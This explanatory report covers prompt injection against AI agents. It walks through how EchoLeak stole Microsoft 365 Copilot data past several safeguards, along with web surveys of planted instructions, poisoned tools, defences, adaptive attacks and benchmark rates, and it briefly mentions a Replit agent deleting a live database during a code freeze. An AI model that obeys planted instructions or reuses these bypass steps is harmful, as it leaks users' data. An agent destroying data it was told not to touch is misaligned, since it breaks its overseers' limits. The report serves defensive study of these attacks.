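Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data through Copilot with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's account of how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

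The first safeguard was a classifier that scanned incoming content for planted instructions. The researchers worded their email as advice to the employee who received it, with no mention of AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot searches the company's data for passages relevant to each question, so an email about one topic would reach the model only when somebody asked about that topic. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each posing as a guide to a different personnel matter, such as leave or new staff induction, and repeated the attack instructions in every section. When an employee later asked about any of these matters, Copilot could retrieve part of the email into its context, alongside the company's own documents.

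The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot also had a safeguard that removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only links written in the usual notation and missed a rarer one. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because a browser loads images automatically, without the employee having to click on anything.

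Copilot's web page allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains, which did not include the attacker's. Microsoft Teams was approved, though, and one of its services would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so that Copilot would not list it among its sources.

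EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not need to open the email or click on a link, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

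*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and classifies it as command injection. That category fits only half of the attack, the overlooked link notation, which relies on special characters that a stricter filter can catch. The email's instructions were in ordinary English and contained no special characters to neutralise.

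EchoLeak is a proven weakness in a widely used product, but it has no known victims. Microsoft says in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers need to do nothing, and that nobody exploited it. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Outsiders largely have to rely on Microsoft's word because it holds the server records.

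The researchers call EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Willison's commentary, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which has the same title as the original, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, since the earlier attacks also smuggled data out in web addresses, but EchoLeak removed the need for a click. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a later entry from June 2026, lists another command-injection flaw in Copilot that allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information.

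### Planted instructions on the open web

EchoLeak was the work of professional researchers. To find out what other people plant, Google searched the public web and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google first looked for well-known attack phrases, such as those telling a model to disregard its instructions. Most pages containing these phrases were articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google had its Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, and people then checked the results.

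Many of the remaining instructions were harmless. Some were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone, and some were requests to include useful context in summaries. Other site owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or tried to keep AI agents out, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data or delete files. These were crude, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

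Google also compared snapshots and found 32 per cent more detections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It does not give the number of detections, so the increase could be 32 detections or 3,200. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend, although Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets.

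Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written 81 per cent of these instructions. Only 2 per cent came from comments and similar contributions by visitors, which is the method most research assumes.

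The researchers added examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to the 15,387 instructions mentioned earlier. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce gibberish; 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse; and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a telltale word. Only 13 were meant to obtain confidential data, and nine of those requested only the developer's instructions to the model.

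Khodayari and colleagues also tried the instructions on 13 models that were summarising web pages. In 5,200 trials, the models complied at most 8 per cent of the time when given a page as plain text, and between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of the time when given it with its structure intact. Most of the instructions were blunt commands to abandon the task, which are probably the easiest kind for a model to recognise.

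Forcepoint, a security company, looked at individual cases instead. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten planted instructions from live websites. Four were in comments in the page's code, four were in text styled to be invisible, one was in the page's descriptive data, and one was in plain view. Some had serious aims:

- sending $5,000 through a PayPal link, with the steps for completing the payment
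- deleting what appears to be a backup folder
- handing over a secret key
- diverting donations to the attacker's payment page

Sewani's conclusion that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon is too confident for several of the ten cases. The instruction on one site was to write a poem about corn, on another it was to include the word "cows" in any summary, and on a third it was labeled as a joke for AIs. The request for a secret key mentioned a "flag", which is what contestants look for in hacking competitions. The PayPal instruction, which Sewani regards as ready for immediate use, is harder to explain as a joke or a contest. It was an attempt to take $5,000, but it isn't evidence that any agent paid.

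VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports on a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 documented 22 techniques for building planted instructions. It also described what it believes is the first observed case of site owners using such instructions to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

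All these searches start from known phrases, so they can miss attackers who use different wording. The EchoLeak email did not mention AI, so a phrase search would probably have missed it. Google also notes that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and no web archive contains private email. The surveys are good evidence that crude attempts are common enough to find, but weak evidence about what skilled attackers do.

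### Malicious tools and skills

Attackers can also publish the tool itself. For its report *Plug and Pray*, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they came from npm and PyPI, the main libraries of ready-made code for JavaScript and Python, and from MCP servers and agent skills.

Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, while 16 per cent used the more traditional method of running code during installation or loading. Among the skills it flagged, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44 per cent included instructions to send data out, and none ran code during installation or loading. A skill is mostly written instructions, so an attacker who publishes one may not need malicious code.

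These percentages are shares of the flagged components, not of all components. If a registry held 10,000 MCP servers and Ox Security flagged 100 of them, the 22 per cent would be 22 servers, or 0.22 per cent of the registry. The survey shows which methods attackers favour, but not how likely a randomly chosen tool is to be malicious.

Ox Security reports that 82 per cent were malicious from the first version it observed, so a careful review before installation has a chance of catching them. However, 67 per cent of the MCP servers ran on their publisher's own machines, where outsiders cannot verify the code.

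### Attempts and confirmed losses

By early December 2026, none of these investigations had identified a person or company that lost money or data to a planted instruction. Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Forcepoint found instructions on websites, and Ox Security found them in tools. Invariant Labs and Aim Labs showed that such attacks could work against real products. Help Net Security also links its cases to well-known products but reports no losses from the injections. The clearest damage it describes happened without an attacker, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executive records while the code was supposed to stay unchanged. A planted instruction could cause an agent with that much access to do the same.

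The lack of confirmed victims may mean that criminals still find ordinary fraud easier, which would fit the crude attempts Google found, or that current models ignore most of what amateurs write. But some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since a scan of web pages can find planted instructions but not the agents that obeyed them. That evidence is in the agents' records, which companies rarely publish and which can look normal even after a theft. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the only trace was the wrong address in a call to a trusted tool.

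## Filters and training against planted instructions

Many defences against planted instructions rely on a model to recognise them. Developers can train or prompt the agent's own model to ignore orders in what it reads, or have a second model screen each tool result before the agent reads it. These defences are fairly easy to add to an existing agent, and the better ones stop most attacks in public collections. They do much worse against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or revises to defeat the particular defence.

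| Defence | When it acts | What it works from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | After the tool returns, before the agent's model reads the result | The text of the result | What the user asked for, and who has authority over what |
| Spotlighting | At the same point | The fact that the text came from outside | Whether the text contains an instruction |
| Instruction hierarchy | In training; the model then applies it at every step | The role label on each message | Who really wrote the text under the label |
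| Training on attacks | In training | Attacks collected in advance | Kinds of attack missing from the collection |
| AgentSentry | After the model proposes an action, before the runtime executes it | Whether the action changes when suspicious text is removed | False data that contains no instruction |

### Classifiers on tool results

Most classifiers in this field are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. A classifier scores each tool result, and the runtime withholds any result that scores too high. In the invoice job, the classifier would check the emails, the attachment and the supplier's record.

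Withholding a tool result that contains an attack also withholds the legitimate data in it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier called PromptGuard on the AgentDojo benchmark with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Against an attack that fakes the markers between chat messages, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16 per cent of the attacked cases, half as many as with no defence. Against an attack written in the style of tool documentation, PromptGuard let 31 per cent through. Another classifier, PIGuard, did better, with an average attack success rate of 3.3 per cent over five attacks, but it reduced task completion under attack from 44 to 34 per cent.

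False alarms can do even more harm. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a Protect AI classifier intervened in more than 60 per cent of tasks that contained no attack. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the share of such tasks completed fell from 78 to 41 per cent.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting leaves the judgement to the agent's own model but gives it a clearer signal of where text came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. The runtime can put special symbols before and after the untrusted text, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or convert it into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

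The Microsoft team tested these versions on 1,000 made-up documents, each with an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, about 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Putting symbols at each end of the document halved that rate, replacing the spaces cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when reading encoded text, so the researchers recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

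Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too, for example to make the untrusted passage appear to end early. In later tests, the symbols gave little protection. In tests by He and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 29 per cent with the symbols and 33 per cent without them. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit with GPT-4o.

A model that strictly obeyed the system prompt would also ignore helpful instructions in the marked text, such as the supplier's request to quote a reference number.

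### Ranking the sources of instructions

The ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages that OpenAI trains into its models is called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, without the developer level. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ be the responses that remain acceptable after the model has considered every source ranked above source $i$, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the responses that source $i$'s instructions allow. Then

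$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under an instruction hierarchy, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. Taken literally, this would not stop the attack on the invoice assistant, because sending the attacker a test payment is compatible with paying the supplier. The hierarchy also needs a rule that tool results cannot add tasks. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, include such a rule, under which tool outputs have no authority to give instructions by default.

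The paper also notes that the runtime has to tell the model which level each input belongs to. If a badly built runtime puts an email's text into a user message, the hierarchy gives the attacker the user's authority.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy using simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret when a lower-ranked message tries to extract it. A second model writes that message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it, so the attacks become harder to resist as training proceeds. Ordinary code grades the answers. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

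The trained model followed the hierarchy in 94.1 per cent of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1 per cent. Its score on OpenAI's internal collection of agent attacks rose from 44 to 100 per cent, but on a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88 to 91. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

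Training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy does not guarantee such results. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was trained this way, but in tests by He and colleagues, attacks from a fixed collection succeeded in 47 per cent of AgentDojo cases.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers plant instructions in tool results and train the model to complete the user's task anyway. The finished agent needs no extra component. Shi, Lin and colleagues report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that this made Google's Gemini models harder to attack with no noticeable loss on other tasks. They do not consider it sufficient alone, because nobody can list every possible attack. They also found that more capable models are not necessarily safer, since models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

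### AgentSentry: testing what changed the next action

AgentSentry, which Zhang and colleagues first published in February 2026, looks for a planted instruction's effect on the agent. When a tool result arrives and the model proposes its next action, the runtime pauses and replays the step without executing anything. There are four versions of the step:

1. The model receives the user's request and the tool result as it arrived. This gives the action the agent is about to take.
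2. An audit question replaces the user's request. It asks whether anything in the tool result tries to direct the agent and, if so, for the exact words and the action they call for. The runtime then deletes those words from a copy of the result and keeps the rest.
3. The model receives the audit question again, with the cleaned copy. If the runtime deleted the right words, the action from version 2 should disappear.
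4. The model receives the user's request with the cleaned copy.

The main comparison is between versions 1 and 4, which differ only in the deleted words. For a proposed action $a$, AgentSentry computes

$$S = p_{\text{original}}(a) - p_{\text{cleaned}}(a)$$

where each $p$ is the share of replays in which the model proposes exactly that action, with the same tools and the same values. The published tests used one replay of each version, so each $p$ is 0 or 1. If $S$ is 1, the action depended on the deleted words. AgentSentry raises an alarm if, in addition, the action from version 2 disappeared in version 3. It also compares scores over three successive tool results and remembers earlier suspicious actions, to catch instructions that take effect later.

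In the invoice attack, the model would propose two transfers in version 1 but only the supplier's in version 4. AgentSentry would then continue from the cleaned email, and the agent would still pay the supplier. The genuine transfer also depends on the invoice, but the cleaned copy keeps the amount and account number.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 949 AgentDojo attack cases with each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, average attack success rates were between 26 and 39 per cent. With 949 cases per model, a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent could still produce no successes. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks. In one set of office tasks, a version that stopped the agent at each alarm, instead of letting it continue from the cleaned text, also blocked every attack, but the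 agent completed only 55 per cent of the user's tasks, against 92 per cent with the full method.

The replays roughly double the running time. With Qwen3-Max, an ordinary task took 38 seconds instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Harder tests exposed some weaknesses in AgentSentry. On longer tasks, where an instruction might take effect many steps later or be spread over several documents, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also made 36 attack variants aimed at its mechanisms. Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so AgentSentry had no instruction to find and delete.

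### Why fixed attack collections mislead

The attacks in a fixed collection predate the defence, so the designers can adjust the defence until it blocks them, and may even train on them. A real attacker can study the finished defence and keep rewriting an attack until it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack was a loop: propose a text, score how well it worked, keep the best attempts and revise them. The researchers ran the loop in four ways:

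- Gradient attacks used the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trained a model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes.
- Search had one language model rewrite the most promising attempts while another graded them from 1 to 10.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success after adaptation |
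|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
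| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on planted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Replays the step with a different request | Search | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

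Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had kept attack success rates as low as 1 per cent, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2 per cent. On a set of scenarios attempted by both automated search and human contestants, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

One attack that got past a classifier was disguised as a company rule about logging calendar changes, and the rule required the agent to delete a file. Many companies have real rules like that.

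The result for MELON is directly relevant to AgentSentry because both defences replay a step with a different request. MELON prompts the model to summarise the tool results and raises an alarm if the model still makes the same tool calls. The attackers beat it by planting instructions that told the model to disregard those instructions when summarising. AgentSentry blocked all 36 attack variants that its designers wrote with its audit question in mind, but that is a much weaker test than attacks from an outside team with a large budget.

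Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. Those attacking classifiers saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product might hide. Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were designed to stop jailbreaks, not planted instructions. The tests also differed between defences, so the table can't show which defence is best. But another study, cited in *AutoPI* (2026), had similar results. Attackers with full access to the model raised their success rates above 50 per cent against all eight agent defences tested.

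### When a larger set of attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers can generate many more attacks to train on, but the November 2026 PIPETTE study (He et al.) found that quantity alone may not help. The study ran two automated attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282.

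The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set with reinforcement learning and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three attacks that neither had seen. They report each copy's result against the attack that was most successful on it. The copy trained on the larger set followed the planted instruction in 47.5 per cent of the tasks, and the other copy did so in 27.5 per cent.

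That is 19 tasks against 11. The researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so neither figure estimates how often attacks succeed in general. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the 19-to-11 result, the differences were only one or two tasks. The study is good evidence that a larger set can fail to help, but weaker evidence that it usually makes the defence worse.

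He and colleagues suspect that the generators kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both generators have rules to encourage variety, but the rules measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, so a model trained on the generators' output may see thousands of versions of the same trick.

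PIPETTE changes the reward. It sorts successful attacks into 32 basic strategies, and a language model then grades how well the known strategies explain each new attack, on a scale $E$ from 0 to 1. The generator's extra reward is

$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

where success is 1 or 0. An attack that works through a familiar trick therefore earns almost nothing extra. With the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen3-4B trained on PIPETTE's attacks had a worst result of 20 per cent, or 8 of the 40 tasks.

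PIPETTE also has its own method for training the agent's model to check whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The method compares how likely the model is to produce each token when told to ignore the planted text and when told to follow it. It rewards tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the text, which gives more precise feedback than a single score for the whole task.

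With both parts in place, fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 0.5 per cent of AgentDojo cases on average, down from 33 per cent. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 65 per cent against 62. The researchers then let an attacker make about 250 attempts at each of the 40 hard tasks on three other models:

| Model | Success of the stronger search attack before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
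|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 10% |

The attacker in these tests was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained no information about PIPETTE. A stronger attacker might succeed against PIPETTE considerably more often. Against Meta SecAlign, the same kind of search succeeded in only 12.5 per cent of the hard tasks here, but in 96 per cent of cases for Nasr and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks. Part of the difference probably comes from the agent, since the small Llama model often failed to carry out attacks even without a defence. He and colleagues have not checked their language-model grader against human judgement, and they do not claim that a lack of variety fully explains the earlier result.

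Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques it tested rather than how many attacks succeeded.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders of filters and training reply that a defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for classifiers, which they say can block unsophisticated attacks. They also designed their experiments to learn whether each defence could be broken, so the results don't show how much effort an attacker would need.

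Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini in the simple instruction-conflict tasks, with bonuses for success. About one attempt in 67 worked on the original model, one in 250 on the version trained to follow the hierarchy, and one in 500 when a second model also checked that version's answers. The share of tasks in which an attacker eventually succeeded fell from 36 to 12 and then to 7 per cent. In these tasks, which were not full agent runs, training and a monitor greatly increased the number of attempts people needed for each success.

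Whether this deters anyone depends on what an attack costs and earns. Suppose an attacker spends $D$ on developing an attack and $c$ on sending it to each of $N$ companies. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $V$ each time, the attacker expects to profit when

$$N(pV - c) > D$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker emails 10,000 companies at one cent per email and gains $5,000 from each success. A filter that cuts the success rate $p$ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the expected takings from about $500,000 to about $50,000. The companies benefit because their losses fall by nine-tenths, but the attacker still profits unless developing an attack with even that success rate costs more than about $50,000. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the contestants beat every challenge for a total prize fund of $20,000.

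The argument that a defense helps by making attacks harder is strongest when each failure sets the attacker back, for example because an alarm leads the company to block the sender, or when every victim needs a different attack. It is weakest when the attacker can test attacks in private, since anyone can run an open classifier such as PromptGuard on their own computer, revise an email until it passes, and then send it to every company that uses the same classifier. Shi and colleagues concentrate on reusable attacks of this kind because one attack that takes little effort can reach many users.

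A filter may therefore be enough for an agent that summarises newsletters and has access to little worth stealing. An agent that can order bank transfers also needs limits enforced outside the model, which still apply when neither the filter nor the model recognises an attack.

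## How often current agents follow planted instructions

Developers report attack success rates for their own models in the system cards that accompany each release. On one widely used benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed a planted instruction in 0.2 per cent of single attempts. In a harder test of the same model two months later, 91 per cent of attempts succeeded. Both figures are sound, but the attackers, tasks and protections differed, so neither is a general attack success rate for the model.

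### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, holds public competitions to hijack agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies co-wrote the research paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

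This competition led to the indirect prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the same two government bodies and several model developers, so some companies helped design a test that ranks their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (24 July 2026) describes the first version, which has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use (operating a graphical interface as a person would). In each scenario, the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files, compromise a system or move money.

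Contestants looked for attacks that worked in these scenarios. After removing duplicates, the builders kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, and Gray Swan now replays them on new models. The main figure is the probability that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

For Opus 5 that probability was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. For Muse Spark, the best model from another company, it was 16.5 per cent.

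A low average across only 28 scenarios can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If a series of 15 attempts succeeded 56 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27, the average would still be 2.0 per cent. That average would understate the risk to a company whose agent does the kind of work in that one scenario.

### Why Opus 5 has two figures

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a rate of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark. The comparable rate for Opus 5 is 4.8 per cent, up from 2.0 per cent on an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark. The newer Opus 5 figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, including some from later competitions.

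| Model | Success within 15 attempts, first version | Success within 15 attempts, enlarged version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

At the same time, Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, so some of the results listed under Opus 5 come from Opus 4.8.

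The larger set of attacks probably explains most of the rise. The figure for Fable 5 also more than doubled from the earlier one reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse too, and Anthropic's classifiers do not apply to it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also compared the runs that Opus 4.8 handled with those that Fable 5.1 handled itself, and found hardly any difference on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled.

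Even the 4.8 and 8.5 figures are not quite comparable. Gray Swan tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on, while Opus 5 ran without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection. That difference should have helped Astra, so it does not explain why Opus 5 did better. The choice of models in the competitions may have favored Opus 5, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, and those models then do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic leaves such models out of its newer comparison for this reason. For models that were not in the competitions, the benchmark measures how well attacks written for other models carry over, which is an easier test than facing people who are attacking the model directly.

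OpenAI's two results for Astra show how much the success rate depends on the set of attacks. In the company's own test, 0.21 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time. Fifteen attempts can succeed at most 15 times as often as one, so the rate for a single attempt was at least 0.57 per cent, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test.

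### One model, many rates

To interpret a published rate, a reader needs to know who attacked, on what kind of task, with how many attempts and against which safeguards. It also matters whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 vary all of these:

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | With safeguards |
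|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Computer use, July | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Coding, July | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |

In the July coding test, about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but a third of the scenarios had at least one success. The computer-use test had almost the same success rate per attempt, but all the successes came in a single scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded.

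Both coding tests used Shade, a Gray Swan attack tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on Opus 5. For the September test, Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and its attacks succeeded in every scenario. Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in that test, but Anthropic reports that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5.

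The July result therefore reflected the attacker's limits as much as the model's strength. Anthropic treats the September result as a stress test rather than a forecast, because a real attacker usually does not know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt. The risk of detection is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to email one company 200 times. If the target is a product on general sale, however, the attacker can buy it too, so lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle.

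Seemingly minor settings can also change how often attacks succeed. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.39 per cent of computer-use attacks succeeded on Opus 5 with "thinking" switched off, meaning the model acts without first writing out its reasoning. Gray Swan later found that thinking had been on by default in those runs. In the corrected September test, 3.57 per cent of attacks succeeded without thinking and 0.18 per cent with it.

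### The browser result

In the browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios when the model ran with auto mode, a set of protections around the model. Without these protections, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. One part of auto mode inspects each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, but it based this on the result with auto mode.

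Auto mode accounts for much of the protection, because it did nearly as well with models that were less resistant on their own. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and in 0.08 per cent with auto mode. For Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, the rate fell from 29.7 per cent to zero. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate without safeguards, 0.93 per cent, although it was not the most capable model.

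Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence that the success rate is low, but it doesn't prove the rate is zero. If attacks could succeed in 2.3 per cent of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include none of those scenarios about one time in 20. The attacks may also have been slightly out of date. Anthropic says that for the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. No attack got past auto mode on Opus 5 in that version either.

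Anthropic's tables do not include utility, so they leave open how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted.

### When another model answers

Fable 5.1 has the best result on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it did worse than Opus 5 against the original coding attacker. In the September tests, 9.26 per cent of attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1 and 2.68 per cent on Opus 5. This happened because the cybersecurity classifier sent 95 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests in this test to Opus 4.8, so the figure mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

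Fable 5.1 may not resist all such attacks. The classifier decided which requests reached it, and the attacks in those requests may have been milder than the rest. The combined figure is the relevant one for users because the product includes the fallback. Adding Anthropic's filter on tool results reduced that figure to 2.05 per cent.

The same arrangement makes it harder to predict how newer models will perform. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but that early testing recorded about 60 per cent fewer of these blocks than with Fable 5.1. Its attack success rate in coding could therefore change even if the underlying model were no better at resisting attacks. The figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cannot replace measurements of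 Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 under the same conditions.

### Repeated attempts: the example of Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and now several generations old, was much more likely to follow planted instructions when an attacker could try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that in a graphical interface with no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts.

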